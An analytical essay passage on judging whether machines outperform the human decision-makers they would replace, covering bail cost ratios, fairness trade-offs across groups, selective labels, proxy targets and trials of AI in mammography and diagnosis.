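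| Decision | Cost of a false negative, if a false positive costs 1 | Act when the probability is above |
|---|---|---|
| Convict a defendant | 0.1 | 91% |
| Supervise a Philadelphia probationer closely | 2.6 | 28% |
| Treat a patient for syphilis | 10 to 100 | 9% to 1% |

Pricing both harms in money to find a ratio distorts the comparison because, as an article in Inquest explains, a rich person can pay more than a poor one to avoid the same harm. Stevenson and Mayson (2022), in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, instead asked people to compare the harms directly by imagining themselves as both a detainee and a crime victim. The median respondent thought a day in jail was as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery, and a month as bad as an aggravated assault. Answers varied little by race, gender, class, or past experience of jail or crime.

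Stevenson and Mayson also count the harm of detention in full for every detainee, because the law presumes that defendants are innocent and forbids punishing them before trial. A simple cost ratio leaves out the harm to detainees who would have reoffended.

This changes the result of the example. Suppose each detention costs 1 and each crime costs *c*. The human detains 100 more people than the machine and prevents 40 more crimes, so the human is better only if *c* is above 2.5. Now suppose that every detention lasts a month and every crime would be an aggravated assault. By the median answer, *c* is then 1:

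| | Cost of detentions | Cost of crimes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human decides | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Machine decides | 140 | 100 | 240 |
| Court releases everyone | 0 | 200 | 200 |

The machine makes better decisions than the human, but releasing everyone would be better than using either. Someone who uses the accuracy threshold principle to choose between a human and a machine could miss this, because the better of the two may still do more harm than good.

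Many people would reject the assumption that a detainee's month in jail counts for as much as a victim's injuries. Stevenson and Mayson admit that the urge to discount harm to people accused of crimes is strong, and that in some cases it seems unjust not to discount it. But someone who wants a discount ought to say how large it is. A 60% discount would make *c* equal to 2.5, and the human and the machine would tie.

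When people cannot agree on a cost ratio, researchers can report results for several. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) does this for programs that decide whether a donated kidney should go to patients in the usual order or out of sequence. It scores each policy at seven cost ratios between 0.1 and 9. If one policy scores best at every ratio that anyone seriously defends, the disagreement does not matter. It does matter in the bail example, because reasonable people could favor ratios above or below 1.5.

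### The same results from three positions

Even people who accept the same figures may look at different parts of them. Here are the results of the bail example as three parties might read them:

| Party | Measure | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless defendants | Share of harmless people detained | 12.5% | **5%** |
| Possible victims | Share of reoffenders released | **30%** | 50% |
| The official in charge | Share of detentions that were justified | 58% | **71%** |

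Defendants, possible victims and officials each care about a different measure, and none of these measures is accuracy. A harmless defendant has good reason to want the machine, which cuts the risk of wrongful detention by more than half, while a possible victim has good reason to want the human. The official may also prefer the machine, because she can defend a larger share of detentions with it.

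In his 2018 tutorial *21 fairness definitions and their politics*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan observed that different stakeholders focus on different measures. He thought the search for one true definition of fairness was unproductive, because "technical considerations cannot adjudicate moral debates".

Mitchell and colleagues explain why the measures fit these positions. The false positive rate describes what happens to people who would not have reoffended, which is what an innocent defendant wants to know. An official who signs a detention order knows only what the program predicted, not who is innocent, so she wants to know how often such predictions are right. Defendants as a whole, including the dangerous ones, may care only about the overall detention rate, which is 24% under the human and 14% under the machine.

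The official may also have personal reasons to favor detention. A terrible crime by a released man draws publicity, while a harmless man in jail can't prove that he would have behaved himself. The Pennsylvania Gazette discusses a Pennsylvania parolee whose release led to four deaths, and notes that such cases can push officials to keep more people in prison. An official who fears the headlines may act as though the cost ratio were 5 when the public would set it at 1.2. In the bail example, she would keep the human even though the machine would serve the public better.

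Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, suggest using error profiles to detect this problem. They regard decision-makers as agents of the public, and these agents may pursue their own interests and use secrecy to hide it. If a system's errors fall heavily on one side, or on one social group, they would presume that its owner should disclose more about how it works, unless the owner can justify the pattern. This seems sensible, since publishing error rates reveals little that would help anyone cheat the system. But a lopsided profile is only a clue, since a good syphilis test would have one too.

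### Why groups with different base rates cannot get equal treatment on every measure

So far the example has treated defendants as a single group. People also want a decision-maker to treat different groups equally. When the groups have different base rates, a decision-maker can almost never do this on every measure that somebody cares about.

Suppose a tool performs equally well on two groups of 100 people by two measures: in each group, 60% of the people it flags would reoffend, and it flags 60% of those who would. But half of group A would reoffend, compared with a fifth of group B.

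| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Rightly flagged | 30 | 12 |
| Wrongly flagged | 20 | 8 |
| Harmless people | 50 | 80 |
| **False positive rate** | **40%** | **10%** |

A harmless member of group A is four times as likely to be jailed by mistake as a harmless member of the other group, even though nobody programmed the tool to be harsher on group A. The tool catches the same share of reoffenders in each group, and the same share of its flags are correct, so a group with more reoffenders also gets more wrong flags. Group A has more reoffenders, so it has more wrong flags, and they fall on a smaller number of harmless people.

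Chouldechova gives the general formula. If *b* is the base rate, *v* is the share of flags that are right and *s* is the share of true cases caught, then

false positive rate = *b*/(1 − *b*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *s*.

If *v* and *s* are the same for two groups and *b* is not, the false positive rates must differ, except in extreme cases such as a tool that never flags anyone wrongly. Chouldechova describes three ways to choose which measure gives way:

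- **Catch different shares of reoffenders.** Group A's false positive rate could come down to 10% while 60% of its flags stayed right, but the tool would then catch only 15% of group A's reoffenders.
- **Accept different false positive rates.** This is the arrangement in the table.
- **Let flags mean different things.** The tool could catch 60% of reoffenders and wrongly flag 20% of harmless people in both groups. Then 75% of the flags in group A would be right, but only 43% of those in group B.

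She thinks the last option may be the best, at least in some cases. But a judge who knew about the difference would have a reason to take a flag less seriously when the defendant came from group B. The option may also require a different cut-off for each group. Since a cut-off reflects how bad a wrongful detention is compared with a mistaken release, that amounts to treating a wrongful detention as worse in one group than in the other. This needs a defence, which could be that group A has already suffered more from bad policing.

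Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They considered three conditions: the scores are well calibrated in each group, reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and people who don't reoffend also have the same average score in both groups. All three can hold only if both groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect.

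A short version of the argument needs only a little algebra. Let *x* be the average score of reoffenders and *y* the average score of harmless people, and suppose both are the same in each group. If the scores are calibrated, the average score of a whole group equals its base rate, so

*b* = *bx* + (1 − *b*)*y*.

Rearranging gives *b*(1 − *x* + *y*) = *y*. This can be true for two different values of *b* only if 1 − *x* + *y* = 0 and *y* = 0, so *x* = 1. Every harmless person then has a score of 0 and every reoffender a score of 1, which is perfect prediction.

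The conflict lay behind the 2016 dispute over COMPAS, an American risk tool whose critics and developer each relied on a different measure. Smola and Smola (2026) report in *The Pokémon Theorem* that researchers had already found similar conflicts between definitions of a fair educational test in the 1960s and 1970s. They also prove that no finite list of fairness criteria can certify that a model is fair. If the data for two groups differ at all, a model can pass every test on the list and still fail another.

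Requiring equal detention rates as well makes the problem harder. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) finds that when base rates differ, a method can have both equal selection rates and equal error rates only if it selects people at random. A lottery that jailed 24% of everyone would meet both requirements but be useless for preventing crime.

These results do not justify every disparity. Smola and Smola show that approximate fairness is still possible, although it requires giving up more predictive power as the gap between base rates grows. Part of the gap may also be an artifact of faulty measurement, such as counting rearrests instead of crimes. Narayanan listed faulty measurement as one common reason for the gap, along with historical prejudice and real differences between groups.

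Philosophers disagree about which measure matters most. Some think algorithmic fairness is only about calibration, while Lippert-Rasmussen denies in *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* that fairness even requires it.

Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the mathematics applies to human judges as much as to machines. Showing that a machine has unequal error rates is therefore not enough to show that people should keep the decision. Suppose the judge it would replace wrongly detained 50% of the harmless people in group A and 15% of those in group B. A machine with rates of 40% and 10% would be an improvement for the harmless members of both groups.

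### Ways to settle the conflict

When parties disagree about which decision-maker to use, the cost ratio already provides a way to choose. It is a *weighted sum*, in which each kind of harm gets a weight and the option with the lowest total is chosen. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (Rahman, Pan and Foulds, 2025) proposes a more elaborate version, in which stakeholders assign weights to accuracy and eight measures of fairness, negotiate over the weights, and see how the results change.

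A weighted sum always gives an answer, and it forces people to state their priorities. But as Mitchell and colleagues note, adding up separate harms resembles utilitarianism, and it has the same well-known problem. Suppose a month of wrongful detention counts as 50 bicycle thefts. The sum then supports jailing one harmless person for a month to prevent 51 thefts, even though no single cyclist loses anything close to what the detainee loses. The result of a negotiation also depends on who takes part and how well they bargain, and people awaiting trial are not in a strong position.

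Another approach is to allow a change only if no party does worse. This avoids the bicycle problem and requires no cost ratio. It is a good test to try first, because there is little to argue about if a machine passes. In the bail example, the machine with the lower cut-off would pass if it detained 145 reoffenders and 95 harmless people.

The original machine would fail, because it releases 40 more reoffenders. But if the court already used that machine, bringing back the human would fail too, because the human detains 60 more harmless people. The rule therefore protects whichever method is already in place, however it got there. What the rule allows also depends on who counts as a party. Harmless defendants as a group might do better under a new machine, even though a particular harmless man whom the old judge would have released goes to jail. Giving every individual a veto would therefore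 block almost every reform.

A third possibility is to give priority to whoever risks the most. Holm and Loi, in *Algorithmic Decision Making and Morally Permissible Risk Imposition*, bring philosophical work on the ethics of imposing risks into the debate about fair algorithms. Who bears a risk makes a large difference here. Suppose the defendants live in a city of 500,000 people and each reoffender commits one crime against a random resident. Replacing the human with the machine raises a resident's risk of being a victim from 0.012% to 0.02%, but lowers a harmless defendant's risk of wrongful detention from 12.5% to 5%. If the crimes are about as bad as the detentions, the defendants have far more at stake, so this rule favours the machine.

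This rule captures what seems wrong with jailing someone to prevent bicycle thefts. It gives a different answer when the danger is concentrated on one person. If a man is likely to attack his former partner, she may face a greater risk than he does, and the rule would protect her first. The answer can also depend on when someone measures the loss. Each resident's risk is tiny before anything happens, but after a murder, the victim has lost more than anyone who spent a month in jail.

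The rule is also too demanding if applied strictly. As long as each harmless defendant risks more than each resident, the court should keep reducing wrongful detentions, and the surest way to do that is to release everyone. A milder version would give extra weight to the people who risk most without ignoring everyone else, but that is a weighted sum again, and somebody has to choose the weights.

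A legislature could choose them. Its members are accountable to voters, and a published ratio would apply equally to everyone. A published ratio would also improve on current American law. Stevenson and Mayson point out that courts may detain a defendant when the government's interest in safety "outweighs" the defendant's interest in liberty, but that the law does not specify how to compare the two.

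The danger is that most voters think they are more likely to be victims of crime than defendants. Stevenson and Mayson suspect that the present system already discounts the welfare of detainees, partly because people imagine them as criminals and partly because they are disproportionately poor and Black or brown. A legislature that set a ratio soon after a notorious murder might write that discount into law. Philadelphia's method has the same weakness, and the agency leaders who set the ratio there are less accountable to voters.

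The person affected could set the weights instead. This suits a patient, who would be harmed by either error, better than a defendant, and the same is true of a right to choose between a human and a machine. Almost any defendant would choose a ratio close to zero, while a frightened neighbour would choose a very high one.

Stevenson and Mayson's survey offers a way round this. It uses an idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked which principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. Someone who might turn out to be either the detainee or the victim has no reason to favour either. The method still relies on people's ability to imagine harms they may never have suffered, and using the median answer means overriding those who fear crime much more, or jail much less, than most people do. Even so, it probably gives a legislature a fairer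 starting point than public opinion after a murder.

A legislature could also combine these approaches, using such a survey to set the cost ratio and then adding limits that apply whatever the total, to protect the people with most to lose. In the bail example, a rule against detaining more than 10% of harmless defendants would exclude the human, and a rule against releasing more than 40% of reoffenders would exclude the machine. With both rules in force, the court could use neither method as it stands and would have to look for a better cut-off or a better tool. If it found none, the legislature would have to relax one of its limits and say whose risk it was willing to increase.

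## How to tell whether a machine beats the people it would replace

In the bail example, we assumed we knew how many of the 1,000 defendants would reoffend if released. A real court can't know this, because it never sees what the people it jails would have done if released. Missing information like this can make a machine look better than the people it would replace when it isn't, or hide a real advantage.

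### Outcomes nobody observes

*Selective labels* are outcomes that are missing because of past decisions. For example, a bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) says this difficulty arises because the data come from the same decision system that people hope to improve.

The missing outcomes affect a machine's training as well as its testing. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that a model trained on released defendants estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend *given that a judge chose to release them*. This can differ from the likelihood for all defendants with the same recorded characteristics if the judge relied on something that is not in the data.

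One remedy, assuming that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records, can make a machine look safer than it is. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) explain this problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. Suppose judges jail every young defendant with a gang tattoo, and the data do not mention tattoos. To use invented numbers, the judges jail 20 of 100 young defendants and release 80, and 8 of those 80 reoffend. A researcher unaware of the tattoos would expect 10% of the jailed group, or 2 people, to reoffend if released. If the true number is 15, a machine that released all 100 would lead to 23 reoffenders, while the researcher would expect 10.

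*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) proposed *contraction*, a method that avoids guessing what jailed people would have done if released. It relies on some judges being more lenient than others. In another invented example, a lenient judge and a strict judge each hear 1,000 similar cases. The lenient judge releases 900 people and the strict judge releases 800. The researcher starts with the 900 and removes the 100 whom the machine ranks as riskiest, as if it had jailed them. That leaves 800, the same number the strict judge released.

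| | Released | Reoffended |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 900 | 180 |
| Strict judge | 800 | 140 |
| Lenient judge, then machine | 800 | 110 |

All 800 people in the bottom row went free, so the researcher knows whether they reoffended. Being stricter prevented 40 people from reoffending when the judge chose whom to jail and 70 when the machine chose.

The method works only if the two caseloads are similar. In New York, bail cases go to whichever judge is working at the time, and Kleinberg and colleagues checked that defendants' recorded characteristics did not vary with the judge's leniency. The lenient judges must also be no better than the strict ones at spotting dangers missing from the data. If they are better, the people they release are unusually safe, and the machine gets credit for the judges' skill. To test for this, the researchers trained a model on people released by the most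 lenient judges and used it to predict the behaviour of people released by stricter ones. If the lenient judges had been more skilled, the model would have underestimated the risk from the stricter judges' releases, but its predictions were about right.

Skill is easy to mistake for strictness. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* gives an example in which judges decide whether people were negligent. One judge finds 59% of people liable and another 51%, so the first looks stricter. But the first judge is much more skilled, holding 95% of negligent people and only 5% of careful people liable, compared with 55% and 45% for the second.

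Contraction shows how well a machine chooses additional people to jail, but a machine that replaced judges would also release some of the people they jail. Kleinberg and colleagues calculated a worst case for those releases by assuming that everyone the most lenient judges jailed would have failed to return to court. Under that assumption, the machine could still achieve 58% of its estimated reduction in missed court dates without jailing more people, or 44% of its estimated reduction in jailing without more missed court dates. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) finds that when judges use unrecorded information, the data may support only a range of results. A range can be enough to show that the machine is better if it beats the judges at both ends.

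Some groups may have no released people to learn from. In New Hampshire, for example, a person arrested for murder may be ineligible for release. Researchers sometimes assume that everyone in these groups would have reoffended, but Mitchell and colleagues think such assumptions are unlikely to hold.

### Measuring the wrong thing

Even when every outcome is recorded, the recorded outcome may not be the one that matters. A *proxy target* is a measurable outcome used in its place, and a machine can predict the proxy very well while doing badly at its actual task.

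The best-known example is in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019). The paper studied a program that American health systems use to find patients who need extra care, such as attention from dedicated nurses. At the hospital it examined, patients with scores in the top 3% automatically qualified for consideration, and doctors reviewed others above the 55th percentile. The program predicted medical costs, although it was supposed to identify medical need.

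Black and White patients with the same score from the program went on to cost almost the same. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. But at the score where patients automatically qualified, Black patients were sicker, with an average of 4.8 chronic conditions compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of conditions, probably because obstacles such as transport, work and distrust of doctors made it harder for them to get care. The program therefore underestimated their needs.

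Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by swapping healthier White patients above the threshold for sicker Black patients below it until the difference in health disappeared. The share of automatically qualifying patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A study that compared this program with doctors at predicting costs could have found the program more accurate and still missed the problem. It is better to test both on something closer to the real goal, and ideally to train the machine on it too. The researchers trained new models on the same data with different targets. The highest-risk group was 14.1% Black when the target was cost, and 26.7% Black when the target was the number of chronic conditions that flared up. The model trained on chronic conditions was worse at finding expensive patients, as its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs instead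 of 16.5%.

Having doctors make the final choice did little to correct the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, and would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. Changing the target worked better. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a target that combined cost and health. By one measure, this reduced the bias by 86%.

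*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* argues that extra information can make predictions worse if a model is trained to predict the wrong outcome. Suppose police patrol one neighbourhood heavily and so catch more of its offenders. Adding defendants' addresses would help a model predict rearrest but could make it worse at predicting crime.

A person may also have aims that the machine's target leaves out. A judge who releases a risky defendant because the defendant is her children's only carer may still have judged the risk correctly. A fair comparison therefore has to cover every outcome the person had good reason to consider.

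### Which human

"More accurate than humans" can mean more accurate than the average person who does the job, the best one, or whoever is on duty. Suppose a machine gets 85% of diagnoses from scans right, the best doctor in the region 92%, the average doctor 80%, and the only doctor in a village clinic 70%. Under the accuracy threshold principle, the clinic should use the machine, but the best doctor's hospital should not. If the clinic can send its scans to the best doctor, however, the machine should be compared with her, and the clinic should not use it either.

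*Man and machine* (2026) notes that much of the research directly comparing risk assessment tools with people tests members of the public recruited online, not professionals. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) found that algorithms' advantage over people was particularly large when people did not immediately learn whether each prediction was right. Real judges don't get such quick feedback, so a test that provides it may make people look more accurate than they would be in court.

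Averages can mislead even when a study uses real professionals. Lowering a machine's cut-off for flagging patients raises its *true positive rate*, the share of sick people it flags, and its *false positive rate*, the share of healthy people it flags. Plotting one rate against the other at every cut-off gives a *ROC curve*. Researchers often plot the average doctor as a point on the same graph and conclude that the machine is better if the point lies below the curve.

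Feng, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms*, explain why this conclusion may not follow. Suppose the machine's true positive rate is always the square root of its false positive rate, and two doctors lie exactly on that curve:

| | False positive rate | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Second doctor | 0.64 | 0.80 |
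| Average of the doctors | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Machine | 0.34 | 0.58 |

The machine is no better than either doctor at telling sick people from healthy ones, and the doctors differ only in how readily they flag a patient. The machine appears to beat them because their ROC curve bends, so their average, the point halfway between them, falls below it.

The gain is real if both doctors see similar patients and the same cost ratio ought to apply to all of them. If each doctor sees 100 sick and 100 healthy people, together they find 100 of the 200 sick people and wrongly flag 68 of the 200 healthy ones. With a single cut-off, the machine would find about 117 of the sick people while still wrongly flagging 68 healthy ones. This improvement comes from consistency, so the hospital could get it without a machine if both doctors adopted the same cut-off.

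The gain doesn't show that the machine is better at diagnosis, and it may not be a gain at all if the doctors have good reasons to use different cut-offs. Perhaps the first doctor's patients face a dangerous operation if flagged, while the second doctor's patients face only a blood test. A single cut-off would then send 34 healthy people for the operation instead of 4.

### A test for replacing individual doctors

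Feng and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the machine with one doctor at a time. Suppose a doctor flags 50% of sick patients and 36% of healthy ones. Depending on its cut-off, the machine could flag 60% of the sick and 36% of the healthy, or 50% of the sick and 25% of the healthy. Any cut-off between these two beats the doctor on both measures, however one weighs missed cases against false alarms.

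A doctor's record may be partly luck, especially if it is short, so the test also allows for uncertainty:

1. Calculate the doctor's two error rates and the range of true rates that could plausibly have produced them.
2. Combine the lowest plausible false positive rate with the highest plausible true positive rate, to give the doctor the benefit of the doubt.
3. Replace the doctor only if this flattering version still lies below the machine's curve.

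For example, if the doctor's true rates could plausibly be as good as 30% and 58%, the doctor stays, because the machine's curve reaches only 55% at the 30% mark. With a longer record, the doctor's best plausible rates might be 33% and 54%. The machine then replaces the doctor, because its curve reaches 57% at the 33% mark. A second, less cautious version of the test simulates many possible values for the doctor's true rates and replaces the doctor if a single machine cut-off does at least as well on both measures in 95% of them.

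The researchers applied both versions to free health checks for couples in China who were planning a pregnancy. Doctors had classified each couple as normal or high risk, and the records showed whether the birth was normal. The study focused on 584 doctors who had each seen more than 300 couples. The cautious version replaced 175 of them, and the other version replaced 269, or 46%. Doctors who had worked only in township clinics were more likely to be replaced than those who had worked only in county hospitals (51% against 40%).

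The researchers then checked the second version on cases they had held back:

| | Abnormal births flagged | Normal births flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors only | 22.6% | 20.7% |
| Machine and remaining doctors | 33.2% | 18.6% |

The mixture did better than the doctors on both measures, but the doctors were easy to beat. As a group, they flagged couples who went on to have abnormal births only slightly more often than they flagged other couples. The improved system still missed two-thirds of abnormal births.

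The test assumes that each doctor applies the same cut-off to every patient. A doctor who sensibly uses a lower cut-off when a mistake would be more serious could look unskilled. The data may also understate the doctors' accuracy. They cover only couples with a known pregnancy outcome, so a couple persuaded by a warning not to conceive would be missing. If a warning persuaded a couple to take precautions that led to a normal birth, it would count as a false positive.

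The result also depends heavily on which side has the burden of proof. When Feng and colleagues made the machine the default and kept only doctors who were clearly better, just 6 or 7 of the 584 stayed. For about 300 doctors, then, the evidence did not clearly favour either side. The accuracy threshold principle does not cover such cases. Under the original test, a weak doctor can keep the job just because their record is too short.

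### What only the person knows

A doctor may notice that a patient is pale and sweating even if the medical record lists only blood pressure. An experiment that gives people the same written summary as the machine removes this advantage, so it is better to compare the machine with decisions people made in their normal work.

When people have useful private information, the best system may keep some of them. Feng and colleagues simulated 2,000 doctors who could all see a symptom missing from the machine's data. 750 of the doctors interpreted everything correctly, and the rest misread another symptom. Replacing only the doctors who failed the test gave better results than the machine could achieve alone. This did not happen with the Chinese data, in which few doctors were above the machine's curve.

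Private information can also make decisions worse. One way to test for this is to build a model that predicts a person's decisions from the recorded facts, as Goldberg did with clinicians. If the unrecorded facts help, the person should do better than the model. The New York judges did worse, and Kleinberg and colleagues concluded that the judges were mostly responding to noise. An average like this could still hide a few sound overrides, as Grove and Meehl acknowledged.

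### Changed conditions

A machine's past error rates are a good guide to its future ones only if the future cases resemble the past ones. *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini, 2018) gives the example of a home pregnancy test that researchers try out on teenagers and that may not work as well for middle-aged women.

Researchers usually test a machine on cases they did not use to train it. This is not enough if they split the cases at random, because both sets then come from the same places and years, as in the Chinese study. Testing the machine on cases from a later period than its training cases, or from another hospital, is more informative. People can also become less accurate when conditions change, so the test should include the people the machine would replace.

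The machine may itself change the conditions. If loan applicants learn which answers lead to approval, more of them will give those answers, making the answers less informative. Replacement also makes later checks harder. Once a machine makes every bail decision, nobody learns what the people it jails would have done if released, and there are no longer lenient and strict judges to compare. A court could avoid this by continuing to assign a random share of cases to several judges.

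### Rare but extreme errors

Practical Ethics' *Would you hand over a moral decision to a machine?* considers a machine that is right 99.99% of the time. The piece argues that people's mistakes are fairly predictable and limited, while a machine can go wrong in bizarre ways. In one case, two simple pricing programs reacted to each other until a book about flies cost $23 million.

Accuracy does not reflect how much each mistake costs. Suppose a person makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 decisions, and each costs $1,000. A machine makes only one mistake in the same 10,000 decisions, but it costs $1 million. The machine is right 99.99% of the time and the person 99%, yet the machine's mistake costs ten times as much as all of the person's mistakes together.

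A reader of the Practical Ethics post objected that people can also make disastrous mistakes, and that programmers can at least trace and fix a fault in a program. The objection is fair for simple programs but weaker for systems that nobody fully understands. A fault in a program can also affect more cases than one judge's odd habit, because it can reach every office that uses the program before anyone notices.

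Ordinary testing is a poor way to find rare errors. If a machine fails with probability *q* in each case, its chance of getting through *n* independent cases without failing is (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls to 5% when *q* is about 3/*n*. So 3,000 flawless decisions rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, and ruling out rates above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. Testers also need to look for failures deliberately by trying unusual cases, and they can limit the damage from faults they miss. For example, a maximum price would have stopped the two pricing programs long before the price reached $23 million.

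### The minimum evidence for a claim

Anyone who claims that a machine is more accurate than people should provide at least the evidence in the left-hand column below. The right-hand column applies this standard to the Chinese study, which is more careful than most.

| Evidence | Chinese study |
|---|---|
| Outcomes for all cases, or a range of results that allows for missing ones | Partial: only couples with a known pregnancy outcome |
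| A target close to what matters, checked for each group affected | Partial: normal or abnormal birth, with no measure of severity |
| A comparison with the people the machine would replace, working as they normally do | Yes: the real diagnoses of 584 doctors, compared one at a time |
| Both error rates at a stated cut-off, with their uncertainty | Yes |
| Results from a later period or another place | No: a random division of cases from 2014 and 2015 |
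| A search for rare and severe errors | No |

The study gives good reason to think the machine predicted abnormal births in 2014 and 2015 better than many of these doctors did. Before replacing any doctors, a health ministry would need to test the machine on recent couples and find out how serious the cases it missed were.

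## Medical diagnosis and treatment

Diagnosis is probably the best case for the accuracy threshold principle, because later events often show whether a diagnosis was right. A pathologist can examine a suspicious lump under a microscope, a laboratory can grow bacteria from a patient's blood, and a tumour that a radiologist overlooked may grow until somebody finds it. But surgeons mostly take biopsies from patients already flagged, so doctors discover false positives quickly, while missed cases may take years to appear.

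Treatment advice is harder to check than a diagnosis. MYCIN, a 1970s program, identified the bacteria likely to be causing an infection and recommended drugs. Moor noted that doctors often have to start treatment before they know which bacteria are responsible. A laboratory could later check the program's identification, but no test could check its choice of drugs, since patients sometimes recover on a poor drug and die on a good one. Experts approved 75% of MYCIN's recommendations, which would be a good result if they approved 70% of each other's but a poor one if they approved 95%.

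### Breast screening

The strongest evidence about AI in diagnosis comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI. Two radiologists read every mammogram in the group without AI. In the other group, a program first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* explains that mammograms with a score of 10 went to two radiologists and the rest to one. The program also helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas.

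*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported the final results. Its main measure was the number of *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening does not detect and doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years of the last one. This is a good measure because it includes cancers in women nobody flagged.

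| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse than screening without AI, and it did. It did not establish the 12% reduction in interval cancers that news reports attributed to AI, because its results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The improvement in sensitivity is less likely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.031).

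Even equal results would have been useful, because the radiologists had much less to read. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that an earlier analysis of the trial found a 44% reduction in their reading workload. But a radiologist still read every mammogram, so MASAI supports replacing the second reader in most cases, not replacing both readers. The trial also can't separate the benefit of sorting the mammograms from the benefit of pointing out suspicious areas.

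### Language models against physicians

Other studies compare doctors directly with language models, the systems behind chatbots. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tested a Microsoft system called MAI-DxO on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The doctor or machine starts with a few sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests until ready to give a diagnosis. A language model with the full case file supplies the answers and makes up a plausible result for any test the published case does not mention.

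MAI-DxO has a single language model play five doctors. One keeps a list of the most likely diseases, another looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, and a third objects to expensive tests. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Without the five roles, OpenAI's o3 model focused on an antibiotic as the possible cause, ordered brain scans and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO asked the patient about hand sanitiser, confirmed the answer with a test, and spent $795.

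| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 doctors | 20% | $2,963 |
| o3 alone | 79% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO, cheaper setting | 80% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO, most accurate setting | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The doctors had a median of 12 years' experience, but all were generalists. The researchers barred them from using search engines, language models or any other online source because the answers to the cases were online. In practice, a family doctor with such a patient would look things up, ask colleagues and refer the patient to a specialist. The study therefore shows that the machine beats an unaided generalist by a wide margin, but not that it beats the hospital team that would normally handle the case.

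None of the 304 patients was healthy, so the researchers could not measure false positives. In ordinary practice, where few patients have any given rare disease, false positives could easily outnumber correct diagnoses.

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) included real patients from a Boston emergency department. OpenAI's o1 model and two experienced physicians each listed possible diagnoses at several stages of a patient's visit. According to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), the model had only the electronic health records and the limited information available to the physicians at the time. Two other physicians graded the lists without knowing who or what had written them.

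The clinical reference service epocrates gives the published results for 76 patients. At triage, when staff know least about a patient, the model's list included the right diagnosis or something very close to it for 67.1% of patients, compared with 55.3% and 50.0% for the physicians. That is nine more patients than the better physician, few enough that chance could account for part of the difference. An earlier version of the study, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, used 79 patients and gives figures for each stage:

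| | o1 | First physician | Second physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| After an emergency doctor's examination | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

The model's lead over the better physician shrank from nine patients to three as more information came in. The two physicians were also giving second opinions from records, and a doctor at the bedside might have done better.

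Brodeur and colleagues point out that emergency doctors are often less concerned with listing the right disease than with how urgent a case is, whether to admit the patient and what to do immediately. In a separate test on teaching cases, the model listed a median of 92% of the diagnoses that would be dangerous to miss, which was not significantly more than the physicians listed.

These results probably understate what current systems can do, because o1 dates from 2024 and much stronger models have appeared since. There has not yet been a trial in which an AI's diagnosis affects patients' care and researchers follow what happens to them. Brodeur and colleagues call for such trials.

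### Doctors working with AI

If a language model diagnoses better than a doctor, giving it to the doctor ought to help. Goh and colleagues tested this in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024) with 50 generalist physicians. All of them could use their normal reference material, and half could also use GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model. A later trial by some of the same researchers asked doctors what to do next for a patient, such as which test or treatment to choose. Brodeur and colleagues report the median scores from both trials:

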